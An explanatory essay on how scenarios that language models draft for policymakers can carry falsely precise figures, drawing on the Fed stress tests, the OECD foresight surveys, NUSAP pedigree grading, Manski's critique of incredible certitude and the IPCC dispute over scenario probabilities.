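# False precision when language models write quantitative scenarios for policymakers

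## Scenarios for policymakers and how language models came to write them

A scenario is a structured account of one possible future, written to test plans rather than to predict. Governments use scenarios to check whether a policy would still work if the world changed unexpectedly. Until recently, groups of experts wrote them, usually in workshops over several weeks. An official can now get a draft in minutes from a language model, an AI system trained first to continue text and then to answer requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models.

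Such drafts can contain exact figures for prices, emissions, deaths or dates. A reader who sees "7.3%" may reasonably assume that someone calculated it and knows the quantity to about a tenth of a percentage point. If the evidence supports only a range of 4% to 12%, the figure has false precision. Few researchers have studied false precision in quantitative scenarios that language models write for policymakers, so much of the evidence comes from related settings.

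### Scenarios, forecasts and conditional estimates

Scenario planning became prominent through the oil company Shell. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts how Shell's planning group wrote a set of scenarios in the early 1970s. In some, the oil-producing states restricted supply; in another, no crisis came and growth continued. When the 1973 embargo began, Shell's leaders had already worked through a scenario of disruption. The scenarios dealt with producers' revenues and oil supply, but they did not forecast the embargo or include the war that set it off.

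Practitioners judge a scenario by criteria that follow from this purpose. It must be plausible, meaning that it could happen, but it need not be likely. Its parts must be consistent with one another, it must bear on the decision at hand, and it should challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure, not just vary one base case. Abdelwahed and colleagues treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible and do not rank them.

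A forecast is a statement about what will happen, or how likely it is, that events can later confirm or refute. "Unemployment will be between 5% and 8% in 2031" is a forecast that anyone will be able to check in 2032. A conditional estimate describes what would follow if stated assumptions held. It is harder to check because the assumptions may never come true.

The annual stress test of large American banks contains both a scenario and a conditional estimate. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) described a severe global recession in which US unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to a peak of 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. The 10% is an assumption the Federal Reserve chose, and it states that the scenarios "are not forecasts". The Federal Reserve's June results show that the 2025 scenario had the same unemployment peak,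 even though it assumed a 7.8% fall in output, compared with 4.6% in the 2026 scenario.

The Federal Reserve then ran its models to estimate what such a recession would do to 32 banks. According to FindKnowDo's summary of the results, *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*, the banks would lose nearly $708 billion, and their highest-quality capital would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2% of risk-weighted assets. These estimates are conditional on the recession, but they could be wrong even if it never comes, since the models may overestimate or underestimate how many borrowers would default in it. Outsiders can at least examine where the assumed figures came from, because the Federal Reserve published the documentation of its scenario-generating models for public comment in November 2025.

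Governments use scenarios mainly under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives this as the main reason for the method and sets out five futures for British departments to test their policies against. The office explains that collecting more data or calculating probabilities will not settle the matter when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. It therefore did not assess how likely each scenario was, though practitioners have long disputed whether scenarios should carry probabilities.

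The office's method shows how much human judgement goes into such a set. For the first edition, in 2023, it drew on more than 70 experts and identified five factors that were both important and highly uncertain, such as how capable AI would become. Two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible or incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The full narratives were written only after that vote. The 2026 edition updated the factors and rewrote the stories using the same general method.

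The scenarios contain few figures. In the one where AI displaces the most office workers, short of a full take-off in AI capability, unemployment reaches "recession-era levels", with no percentage given. Elsewhere, the economy could grow "by as much as a third" over the 2030s. Both phrases give a policy team something to plan around without implying that the future can be predicted to one decimal place.

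### Who writes the story and who supplies the figures

When a scenario needs detailed numbers, people have usually split the work. Writers and experts decide the story, such as how fast the population grows, whether countries trade freely, and which technologies spread. Modellers translate the story into inputs for a quantitative model, run it, and report results such as energy demand. CFG, a European think tank, gives two examples. The Shared Socio-economic Pathways, which the UN's climate panel uses, combine global narratives with modelled socio-economic baselines, and Shell's 2025 energy scenarios use stories to present the results of an energy-system model.

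This arrangement is slow and expensive. Abdelwahed and colleagues list further weaknesses of the workshops where experts write the stories. A workshop has time for only a few factors and produces three to five narratives, participants tend to favour futures that feel familiar, and nobody can repeat the exercise each time conditions change. Public bodies and smaller organisations therefore do not hold them often.

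Researchers tried to automate scenario writing before language models could write a convincing story. IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor, for instance, generated chains of events, scored them by estimated likelihood and grouped them into scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues' program, Polyscene, uses no language model to write its scenarios. An analyst specifies which events can happen and under what conditions, and the program finds the different outcomes that a limited number of events can lead to. Given six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021 and at most five events, it produced eight narratives about which countries would go to war. Three wars broke out among those countries in the next five years, and each is the ending of one of the eight narratives. But someone has to write Polyscene's formal rules first, while a language model needs only a request in ordinary words, which probably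 explains much of its appeal to a busy policy team.

When one language model writes both the story and the figures, it generates a percentage the same way it generates the words around it, as a likely continuation of the text, unless it runs a calculation or looks up a source, as current models can. An analyst who doubts a simulated figure can change one assumption in the equations and see how far the result moves, but a figure that a language model wrote directly has no equations to examine. The analyst can ask the model to explain the number, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced it.

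The old arrangement also let writers and modellers correct each other. Modellers could find that a story was inconsistent, for example because its economic growth would need more electricity than its power stations could supply, and send it back to the writers. A single draft from one language model gets no such check unless somebody adds one. Abdelwahed and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that scenarios drafted by language models read smoothly but are often inconsistent, and that invented facts make them less credible.

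A language model can be used while keeping the division of labour. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of language models in social simulation, describes systems in which a conventional simulation generates all the quantitative results and the language model only puts them into words. It describes this use as comparatively low-risk. But even when the figures are correct, the narration can mislead by adding causes that the simulation does not contain or stressing patterns that the statistics do not support.

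### How far the practice has spread

Writing scenarios is part of strategic foresight, which Cass-Beggs, Markle and colleagues in the OECD's foresight unit describe as a structured way of exploring possible changes and what they imply for decisions today. The fullest evidence on AI in this field is a survey that the OECD ran with the World Economic Forum in mid-2025, published as the Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). It covers 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, found through three professional networks: the OECD's community of government practitioners, the Forum's Global Foresight Network and the Dubai Future Foundation's network. These specialists may be keener on new methods than the average policy official, so the results do not describe governments as a whole.

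Two-thirds of the report's 167 respondents already used AI in their foresight work. Of those, 63% said their organisation used it for scenario development, 69% for trend analysis and 60% for scanning for emerging issues. About 42% of all respondents, or some 70 people, therefore reported that their organisation used AI for scenario development. Respondents were asked only how their organisation applied AI, so their answers don't show how many had drafted a scenario with it themselves.

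"AI" in the survey does not always mean a language model, although the tools respondents named most often (Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) are all assistants based on one. Most users kept to simple tasks early in a project, such as gathering and summarising material. A smaller group used AI to develop and challenge their ideas, which could include having it suggest scenarios from documents they uploaded. Very few had built it into the whole process. None of the questions charted in the survey report concerns numbers inside scenarios, so the survey is direct evidence that practitioners use AI for scenario work, but not of how precise the resulting figures are.

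In the private sector, 93% of respondents agreed that they had the relevant skills to use AI in foresight, compared with 53% in the public sector, 57% in civil society and 59% in academia. Respondents were judging their own skills, and the report does not state how many came from each sector. The private-sector percentages in its charts would all fit a group of about 15 people, in which case 93% means 14 of them. The gap between the private and public sectors is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

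The report found no large differences in actual use between sectors, though scenario development was most common in the private sector and civil society. Respondents were generally positive about AI's usefulness, except those in the public sector. Public-sector respondents also mentioned data-security rules, which can stop officials from giving a model the internal documents that a good scenario would need.

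The organisers sorted users' reservations about AI, and the most common concerned the quality and trustworthiness of the output (30%), followed by the difficulty of seeing how a tool had reached its answer (12%). The report ranks these by how often people mentioned them, so 30% should not be read as a share of all 167 respondents. Some respondents said that checking the output had turned the exercise into an audit. Only 27% of those using AI said that their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for it. The World Economic Forum and the OECD also warned that, although AI could make foresight more widely available, poor results may in the longer term lead decision-makers to lose trust in foresight altogether.

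Leam (2026) reports in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* that civil servants also increasingly rely on language models to read and analyse policy documents. Any figures a model gets wrong while doing this could later enter a scenario as background.

### The OECD's recipe for instant scenarios

Two staff members at the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation have published a detailed account of how to draft scenarios with a language model. Each had a strategy meeting coming up and, in their words, "minutes, not weeks". The OECD's *Instant Scenarios* is written for experienced futurists, and half of the available time went on work that the two did themselves. They decided what the scenarios were for. Then they listed their organisation's aims, the outside players it dealt with and the wider factors it could not control, such as elections. Only after that did they turn to the model,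 with seven prompts:

1. The user supplies the background: the organisation, the players around it and the wider factors.
2. The model lists the most important objectives for the organisation's strategy.
3. It lists hypothetical changes among the surrounding players that could plausibly disrupt those objectives.
4. It does the same for the most surprising and consequential political, economic, technological, social or environmental changes.
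5. It combines these elements into four contrasting and coherent stories, each with a catchy name.
6. For each story, it writes two questions that the organisation should ask itself now.
7. It puts everything into a table, with a column for each story and rows for the main changes, opportunities, threats and strategic questions.

The user corrects each answer before moving on. At the third and fourth steps, the user can also add forecasts or early signs of change from other research. At the fifth, the user checks the stories for hallucinations, meaning things the model made up and presented as fact.

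No prompt asks for a price, a rate, a death toll or a probability. The closest thing to a quantity about the future in the recipe is an optional timeframe. The recipe also doesn't tell the model to leave figures out. If a story includes an unemployment rate, the model has either taken it from the user's background notes or added it unasked. The check for hallucinations is a weak defence against figures the model adds. A reviewer can look up a false statement about last year but not an invented rate for 2031, and the paper reminds users that scenarios are fiction and that unbelievable things do happen.

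The authors acknowledged the limited quality of the result, calling it "fast-food foresight". In their view, a team could perhaps use unreviewed output for an informal talk in the office, if everyone there reads critically and understands that every scenario is fiction. An official publication has higher standards of truth, analysis and objectivity, which the output would not meet without a thorough review. They also told users to disclose where they had used AI. These limits protect readers only while the draft stays among those colleagues. The authors suggested summarising the scenarios in a briefing note, and a table from the seventh prompt is easy to paste into one.

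### Calibration, coverage and anchoring

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. A well-calibrated forecaster who attaches 70% confidence to each of 100 statements will be right about roughly 70 of them. Coverage is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. Someone who gives 90% ranges for 100 quantities should capture about 90 of the true values. If only 50 fall inside, the ranges were too narrow. Both measures require true answers, so researchers can apply them to forecasts and factual questions but not directly to a scenario that may never happen.

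Anchoring is the tendency for a number people have already seen to influence their later estimates. Abdelwahed and colleagues note a similar effect in scenario workshops, where the first assumption proposed can draw every narrative towards it. Scenario planning is supposed to counter such biases, but the evidence that it does is mixed. A figure in a language model's first draft could plausibly anchor a policy team in the same way, even if everyone on the team knows that the scenario is fiction.

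The following passage is an invented example of this kind of text. Its country is imaginary, and its three exact figures, for unemployment, electricity prices and retraining, are not based on any data or calculation.

> *Invented scenario.* Companies automate clerical work faster than their former staff can retrain, and unemployment reaches 7.3% in 2031. New data centres compete with households for power, pushing the wholesale electricity price to €94.60 per megawatt-hour. The government responds with an emergency retraining scheme, and 412,000 people enrol in its first year.

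## What false precision is and how to recognise it

A number has false precision when its implied range is much narrower than its warranted range. The implied range is what a reader can infer from the last digit. A figure of 7.3% suggests a value between 7.25% and 7.35%, because anything outside those limits would round to a different figure. The warranted range is the one the available evidence supports at a stated level of confidence.

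The 7.3% unemployment rate in the invented scenario implies a range of 7.25% to 7.35%, which is 0.1 percentage points wide. If the evidence supported a range of 4% to 12% with 90% confidence, the warranted range would be 8 points wide, or 80 times as wide as the implied one.

Rounding only partly solves the problem when the range to convey is 4% to 12%. "7%" implies 6.5% to 7.5%, which is an eighth of the width needed. "10%" implies 5% to 15% if the reader assumes rounding to the nearest ten, which is wide enough but centred too high. No single figure conveys the range, so the writer has to state it.

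The confidence level matters because, with the same evidence, a range must be wider to be more likely to contain the true value. The experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* used an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. The 68% range was 1,448,500 to 1,519,500. The 95% range was twice as wide, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and the 99.99% range was twice as wide again. Even the 68% range spans 71,000 people, while a figure given to the nearest thousand implies a range of only 1,000.

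The definition sets no threshold for "much narrower", and a fixed ratio would not work. *Good Laboratory Practice for Rounding Expanded Uncertainties and Calibration Values* (2019), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example in which a laboratory reports the correction for a weight as 1.36 mg ± 0.58 mg. The last digit alone would imply a range 0.01 mg wide, and the stated range is 116 times as wide. That ratio is larger than the one for 7.3%, but the number doesn't mislead readers, because the uncertainty is given next to it and they don't have to infer a range from the digits.

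Under deep uncertainty, experts disagree about what range the evidence warrants, so the ratio may be impossible to calculate. An unemployment figure of 7.3% given without a range is still falsely precise if none of them thinks the evidence is good enough to estimate unemployment to a tenth of a point.

### Other faults in a number

An error is a difference between a stated value and the true one, as when a draft gives last year's unemployment rate as 5% but it was 6%. A numeric hallucination is a figure that a model has invented or altered, such as a claim that 38% of clerks refused retraining, attributed to a government survey that does not exist. Overprecision, which researchers can also test for in language models, is the habit of giving ranges that are too narrow, as when a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. Bias is a tendency to miss in one direction,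 as when a finance ministry's growth forecasts are too high nine years in ten.

One figure can have several of these faults, but each needs a different check. A reader needs the true value to find an error, the supposed source to find a hallucination, and many estimates to find overprecision or bias. False precision can be spotted in a single forecast, before the outcome is known, by checking whether the evidence supports that many digits.

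A falsely precise number can therefore turn out to be right. Unemployment in the imaginary country might reach 7.3% in 2031, but the evidence available at the time of writing would still have supported only the range from 4% to 12%. That range contains 81 values when counted in tenths, so if all were equally likely, the writer would have had about a 1-in-81 chance of naming the right one. Conversely, a writer who gave 4% to 12% with 90% confidence would be wrong if unemployment reached 13%, but the statement would still have been honest, because one in ten such ranges should miss.

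Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992), in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, use a marksman to separate precision from accuracy. If the rifle's sight is faulty, the shots can land close together but far from the bullseye, so they are precise but inaccurate. A falsely precise forecast claims precision without the evidence for it, much as if someone fired a single shot and described it as a tight cluster.

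### Hard cases

A simulation needs a single value for each input, such as the 10% unemployment peak in the Federal Reserve's stress test. That 10% is not falsely precise, because there is no truer figure that the Federal Reserve should have found. But the results can be falsely precise if they depend heavily on the value chosen. Climate economists, for example, have long disagreed about the discount rate, which sets how much less a future cost counts than a present one. A lower rate favours faster cuts in emissions. In *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) describes how he and two colleagues let the rate lie anywhere in an interval covering those that earlier studies had used, instead of picking one.

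Extra digits are also harmless during a calculation. NIST tells laboratories not to round intermediate values, because small rounding errors can build up. An economy that grows by 2.4% a year is 27% larger after ten years, but an analyst who first rounds the rate to 2% will get 22%. The analyst should keep the extra digits in the spreadsheet and round the result before putting it in the story.

A correctly copied official statistic can still be falsely precise. A policy team that starts its scenario from the official figure of 1,484,000 unemployed people has left out a 95% range 142,000 people wide, which it may never have seen. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found that official statistics in England and Wales expressed uncertainty only to a limited extent and not very prominently, despite the strong example of the Bank of England. If the team never saw the range,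 the false precision began with the publisher or whoever first left the range out, and the team passed it on.

Ranges can be falsely precise too. "4.13% to 11.87%" has a reasonable width, but each end is an estimate, and the writer would need to know it to a hundredth of a percentage point to justify the decimals. NIST allows two significant digits in an uncertainty, which its laboratories calculate by a documented procedure. A policy team relying on judgement rarely knows its uncertainty that well and should write "about 4% to 12%".

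Round numbers are harder to classify. If a model writes "10%" with no more basis than it had for 7.3%, the figure implies less precision but is just as unfounded. Its implied range is also unclear, because a zero can be a measured digit or a placeholder. Costanza and colleagues illustrate this by adding 5 to 1,000,000. The answer, 1,000,005, is arithmetically correct but probably nonsense unless somebody counted the million exactly.

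Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues against rounding as a way to signal a guess. Someone who thinks there is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan may prefer to say "10%" or "pretty unlikely", for fear of seeming overconfident. Lewis would keep the 12% and state separately how resilient it is, meaning how little more information would be likely to change it. His argument does not justify giving the 12% without that second statement, or giving a figure such as 7.3% that nobody estimated.

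A writer can also claim too little. If the evidence supports 4% to 12% and unemployment is now 3%, "unemployment may rise" hides useful knowledge. This fault could be called false vagueness. Manski makes a related complaint about a 2025 report by the US National Academies on greenhouse gases. The report concluded that emissions harm Americans' health and welfare and that the harm will grow with every ton, but it described the harm in words and did not discuss what cutting emissions would cost. It usually called things uncertain without saying how uncertain they were. The committee was asked a yes-or-no question, so it may not have been hiding anything. Still, Manski is right that nobody could use the report to compare one regulation with another.

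It is better to use the most precise form the evidence supports. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* describes a scale by Risbey and colleagues that runs from a full, well-defended probability distribution through percentile bounds to rough first-order estimates. "May rise" belongs near the bottom of such a scale, for cases where the writer cannot defend even a rough estimate of the size of the rise.

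### Manski on incredible certitude

A writer can follow every rounding rule and still claim too much. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, criticises analysts who make firm predictions that rest on assumptions they cannot support. He argues that conclusions come from data and assumptions together, so with the same data, an analyst can reach a stronger conclusion only by making stronger assumptions, which are less credible. He calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A single exact figure for a complicated policy usually needs very strong assumptions.

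Manski names six practices that produce incredible certitude:

- Conventional certitude is a prediction that people generally accept as true although it may not be.
- Dueling certitudes are contradictory predictions that analysts reach from different assumptions. In the 1990s, one study put the yearly cost of cutting US cocaine use by 1% through control in the source countries at $783 million, and another put the cost of similar efforts at a few tens of millions.
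- Conflating science and advocacy means choosing assumptions because they lead to a conclusion the analyst already wanted.
- Wishful extrapolation means using untenable assumptions to apply findings to a new situation. A drug trial that measures cholesterol for two years, for example, may not show how many heart attacks the drug will prevent.
- Illogical certitude comes from faulty reasoning, such as treating a failure to reject a hypothesis as proof of it.
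- Media overreach is premature or exaggerated reporting. In 2010 the *New York Times* told readers that a standout kindergarten teacher was worth about $320,000 a year, when the only public account of the research was a set of conference slides.

Manski's main official example is from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the budgetary effects of bills for the US Congress. In March 2010 its director wrote that the health-care reform then before Congress would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over 2010–2019. The 25-page letter gave no range for that figure, and the press largely reported it as fact. But for the following decade the CBO gave only a "broad range" of between a quarter and a half of one percent of GDP. Manski saw no good reason to express uncertainty only from year eleven, since patients and doctors could change their behaviour soon after the law passed.

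Manski quotes the economist Alan Auerbach, who wrote in 1996 that estimates of how tax changes affect revenue were often so uncertain that an honest analyst could report half or twice the published number. If the same were true of the $138 billion health-care estimate, the range would run from $69 billion to $276 billion. That is 207 times as wide as the $1 billion range implied by rounding to the nearest billion.

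Even that may be too narrow. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, rejected the agency's assumptions and calculated that the reform would increase deficits by $562 billion. He gave no range either. The two estimates were $700 billion apart and differed on whether the deficit would rise or fall. Rounding the CBO's figure to "about $100 billion" would have made it look less precise, but Congress still would not have learned that other assumptions could reverse the conclusion. Manski's account covers this problem, which checking significant digits would not reveal.

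Analysts can reveal false precision by showing what follows from each set of assumptions. Manski describes doing this with Daniel Nagin in 1998, using data on young offenders in Utah. If judges chose the sentences that minimised reoffending, the data suggested that confining every offender would lead to more crime than treating them all outside institutions. If judges confined only those they considered high-risk, the same data suggested that confining everyone would lead to less crime. Manski made a simpler proposal for the CBO, which was to publish a low and a high estimate for each bill. British departments already had to give upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of legislation.

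His approach does require someone to judge which assumptions are credible, and he accepts that analysts may never agree on that.

### NUSAP

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, writing with Costanza, point out that significant digits don't show how good a number is. The researchers who produced a figure may know that it is weak, but once it reaches policymakers, people tend to assume that it is good. Their notation, NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree), keeps that knowledge with the number. The spread is the range around the number, the assessment rates its reliability, and the pedigree records how people produced it. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, explains in its guidance that these three cover inexactness, unreliability and ignorance respectively.

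Costanza and colleagues score the pedigree from 0 to 4 in three columns:

| Score | Model | Data | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory | Experimental data | Total |
| 3 | Theoretical model | Historical or field data | High |
| 2 | Computational model | Calculated data | Medium |
| 1 | Statistical processing | Educated guesses | Low |
| 0 | Definitions or assertions | Pure guesses | None |

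They apply the system to a World Resources Institute forecast that the Earth's average temperature would rise by between 1.6°C and 4.5°C over about 40 years. They first rewrite the forecast as 3°C ± 50% (1.5°C to 4.5°C), which they consider more faithful to the science. The forecast came from a computational model that used calculated data, and it had medium acceptance, so it scores 2 in every column. They then add the scores and divide by the maximum of 12 to get a grade of 0.5, which makes the full entry "3 °C ±50% [0.5]".

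The grade can expose weaknesses that rounding rules don't detect. Suppose the invented scenario's figure of 412,000 people enrolling for retraining came from multiplying 1,240,000 displaced clerks, a number from a good survey, by a guessed enrolment rate of 33.2%. The product is 411,680. Both inputs have three significant digits, so the usual rule lets the writer round it to 412,000. Under NUSAP, a product takes the lowest grade among its factors. If the survey has a grade of 0.8 and the enrolment rate is a pure guess with a grade of 0, the 412,000 also has a grade of 0.

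Subtraction can also produce a result that is much more uncertain, relative to its size, than the numbers it came from. Costanza and colleagues subtract 92 ± 1 from 95 ± 1 and get 3 ± 2. Each starting number is uncertain by about 1%, but the difference is uncertain by about 66%. They therefore reduce the grade when two nearly equal numbers are subtracted, in some cases by half. A scenario has the same weakness when it reports a small difference between two large estimates, such as a budget balance.

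The grades depend on judgement. Funtowicz and Ravetz's *Indicators* gives the same warming forecast a four-column pedigree of 2, 2, 3 and 1. Those scores also average half of the maximum, but Funtowicz and Ravetz rate the forecast "Low" because they are judging its usefulness for decisions. Costanza and colleagues warn that the grade is a suggestive index and not a measurement, so a grade of 0.47 would itself be falsely precise.

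NUSAP also works only if somebody knows how the number was produced. A 7.3% that a language model wrote without a calculation or a source is an assertion and a pure guess, and no experts have accepted it. So it scores 0 in all three columns, and would score the same if the model had written "about 7%".

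## Whether a number in a scenario makes a claim

A policy team could accept that nobody estimated the 7.3% in the invented scenario and still defend it. The scenario is fiction, they might reply, so the figure doesn't claim that unemployment will be 7.3%. This defence has three premises:

1. A scenario is a supposition.
2. A supposition asserts nothing about the world.
3. Something that asserts nothing cannot be falsely precise.

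If all three premises are true, no number in any scenario can be falsely precise. The third premise is sound. A figure needs evidence only if the writer uses it to make a claim. The Federal Reserve's 10% unemployment peak was not falsely precise because it was an assumption.

The second premise holds for a bare supposition, but a government that puts a scenario in a planning exercise also implies that the scenario deserves attention. *Global-Change Scenarios* (US Climate Change Science Program, 2007) pointed out that developers must think even an extreme scenario likely enough to justify the time spent on it. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) requires every climate scenario in the new international set to be plausible, which it defines as having a non-negligible likelihood. It judged the highest emissions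 pathway of the previous set implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions trends.

When developers put a number in a scenario, they make only a weak claim, which does not extend to the exact digits. The Climate Change Science Program gives the example of a scenario with economic growth of 4% a year. The developers enter 4% because the model needs a number, but it stands for a broad range of rates that would all count as "high" growth. They are claiming only that high growth is worth considering. An input of 4.13% would work equally well in the model, but readers would find it harder to recognise as standing for a range.

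The first premise fails, because most scenarios contain more than suppositions.

### Stipulated, derived and background figures

A stipulated figure is an assumption the writer chose. A derived figure is supposed to follow from the assumptions, and a background figure describes the world as it is or was. The Federal Reserve's stress test has all three. The 10% unemployment peak is stipulated, the $708 billion in bank losses is derived, and the banks' starting capital ratio of 12.8% is background.

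The stipulated figure is the only kind that cannot be falsely precise. A background figure makes a factual claim, whatever the story around it, and it can go out of date. In the previous round of climate scenarios, according to Van Vuuren and colleagues, the historical data ended in 2015, but modellers did not finish the climate simulations until about 2020. By then, several years of the projected period had already passed.

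A derived figure is an estimate conditional on the scenario's assumptions, and it can be too precise even if everyone accepts them. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) gives projections for a medium scenario in which emissions roughly follow current policies. In 841 runs of a simple climate model, the median warming by 2100 was 2.8°C, and the middle 90% of results ran from 2.1°C to 3.7°C. That range is 16 times as wide as the 0.1°C implied by "2.8°C". The paper states the range, but a scenario writer who copied only the median would create false precision, even though the emissions pathway itself is just a supposition.

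The step from assumption to result can also be wrong. Suppose a scenario has public debt rise to 95% of GDP and growth stall as a result. The 95% is a legitimate assumption, but whether growth would stall depends on how debt affects it. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2015) recounts how the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff identified 90% of GDP as the level above which debt would hamper growth. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst later found a coding error in the work and rejected the threshold. By then, advocates of austerity had used it to support their policies.

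Sometimes a writer presents a guess as a derived figure. In 2002 an office in the US Department of Defense asked a consulting firm, the Global Business Network, for a scenario of abrupt climate change. According to the Climate Change Science Program, the consultants assumed that conditions similar to those of a cold period 8,200 years ago would occur by 2020. In the scenario, shortages of food, water and energy then produced 400 million migrants between 2010 and 2020. The consultants worked out these social effects by judgement, although the 400 million reads like a consequence of the assumed cooling. The evidence probably supported a much wider range than the 350 to 450 million that the figure implies.

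All three figures in the invented scenario also read as derived, because the text presents each one as the effect of a cause, although no calculation connects the two. The team could turn the 7.3% into a stipulation by writing "suppose that unemployment reaches 7%", but they would then have to stop presenting it as a result of automation.

### The dispute over the IPCC's emissions scenarios

Around 2001, climate researchers had a closely related argument about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions up to 2100, which its experts developed from storylines using six computer models. The experts gave no probabilities. They called the six main scenarios "equally sound" but said this did not mean they were equally likely.

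The results were nevertheless specific. Emissions in 2100 were 30 billion tonnes of carbon in one main scenario and 5.2 billion in another. Critics asked how likely emissions were to end up above the first figure or below the second, and whether the full set of scenarios covered 90% of the possibilities, 99% or all of them.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider wanted experts to supply the probabilities. As the IPCC (2007) later summarised his position, decision-makers would otherwise assign their own, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, objected that the problem involved deep uncertainty, so probabilities based on expert opinion might misrepresent what was unknown.

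Schneider was right about what users would do. The Climate Change Science Program found that many users assumed the probabilities they needed, for instance by counting scenarios or treating every value in the full range as equally likely. Counting is a poor method because developers could make high emissions look more likely just by writing more high-emissions scenarios. But the users' behaviour does not prove that experts would have produced well-founded probabilities, which Grübler and Nakicenovic doubted.

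Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) gave a fuller reply in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They warned that decision-makers tend to treat any probability distribution as a true measure of how likely future events are, a mistake they called the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", after the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. They proposed instead starting with the available policies and looking for the conditions under which each would fail.

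They explained the difference with a model that analysts run thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs. In the usual approach, the analysts weight the inputs by probability and report a distribution of results, such as the temperature in 2100. In the alternative, they separate the runs where a policy performs well from those where it performs badly, then find what the bad runs have in common. The analysts might conclude that policy A is better than policy B for anyone who thinks that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by more than 3.5°C. Officials can use that result without first agreeing on an exact probability.

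In such an analysis, analysts stipulate the thousands of input values, so the decimals in those values do no harm. The 3.5°C threshold, however, is derived and depends on the model. Lempert and colleagues accepted that their approach was subjective too, since analysts still choose the models, the input ranges and the policies to compare.

The Climate Change Science Program took a position between the two camps. It found the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario's main output is one quantity or very few, because a probability can then apply to the interval between two values. The case was weakest for complex stories, because it is hard to define where one ends and the next begins. The IPCC's scenarios started as stories, but most users took the emissions figures and largely ignored the storylines. The program concluded that developers whose main output is quantitative may have a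 duty to give more information about likelihood. The same reasoning should apply to a language model's scenario if officials are likely to copy its figures into a briefing without the story.

Researchers have not settled the matter. Van Vuuren and colleagues still assign no probabilities, because doing so would require subjective judgements that their field does not widely share. But they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between, which gives users some guidance without a numerical probability.

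Users often read scenarios as forecasts. The National Academies' *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011), a workshop summary, notes that people outside the modelling community often, perhaps mostly, regard emissions scenarios as predictions. According to the Brookings Institution's *The rise of the futurists*, policymakers also use fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI.

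Hausfather and colleagues describe how many people presented RCP8.5, a scenario published in 2011, as "business as usual", even though its emissions were higher than those in about 90% of the scenarios then available that assumed no further climate policy. This happened partly because the energy modellers who developed it and the climate scientists who used it communicated poorly. After the 2026 set of scenarios left out its successor, President Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG". RCP8.5 assumed worst-case emissions, so it could not be wrong in the way a forecast can, but years of describing those emissions as the expected path had made his claim easier to believe.

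### How detail can make a story feel more likely

Every detail that could turn out otherwise makes a story less probable. Suppose a scenario contains five developments, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the first two is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the chance of all five is 33%. Readers may still find the more detailed story more probable, because the extra details explain how one event leads to another. Psychologists call this the conjunction effect, or the conjunction fallacy when someone judges two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

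Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, ran an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Relations could be suspended with or without an invasion, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first.

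The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and over three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together. The effect was smaller in a question about oil, where the forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in US consumption at 0.22%, but at 0.36% when the question also mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices. Each person saw only one version, so nobody had the chance to notice the contradiction.

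Another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman suggests that a causal link between two things makes people more likely to judge both together as more probable than one alone. They asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. Of 115 students, 58% wrongly chose the second answer. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, only 29% of another group made the mistake. Scenario writers are supposed to link events by cause and effect, so the format encourages this error. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but warned that using them as the main way to judge probabilities "can be highly misleading".

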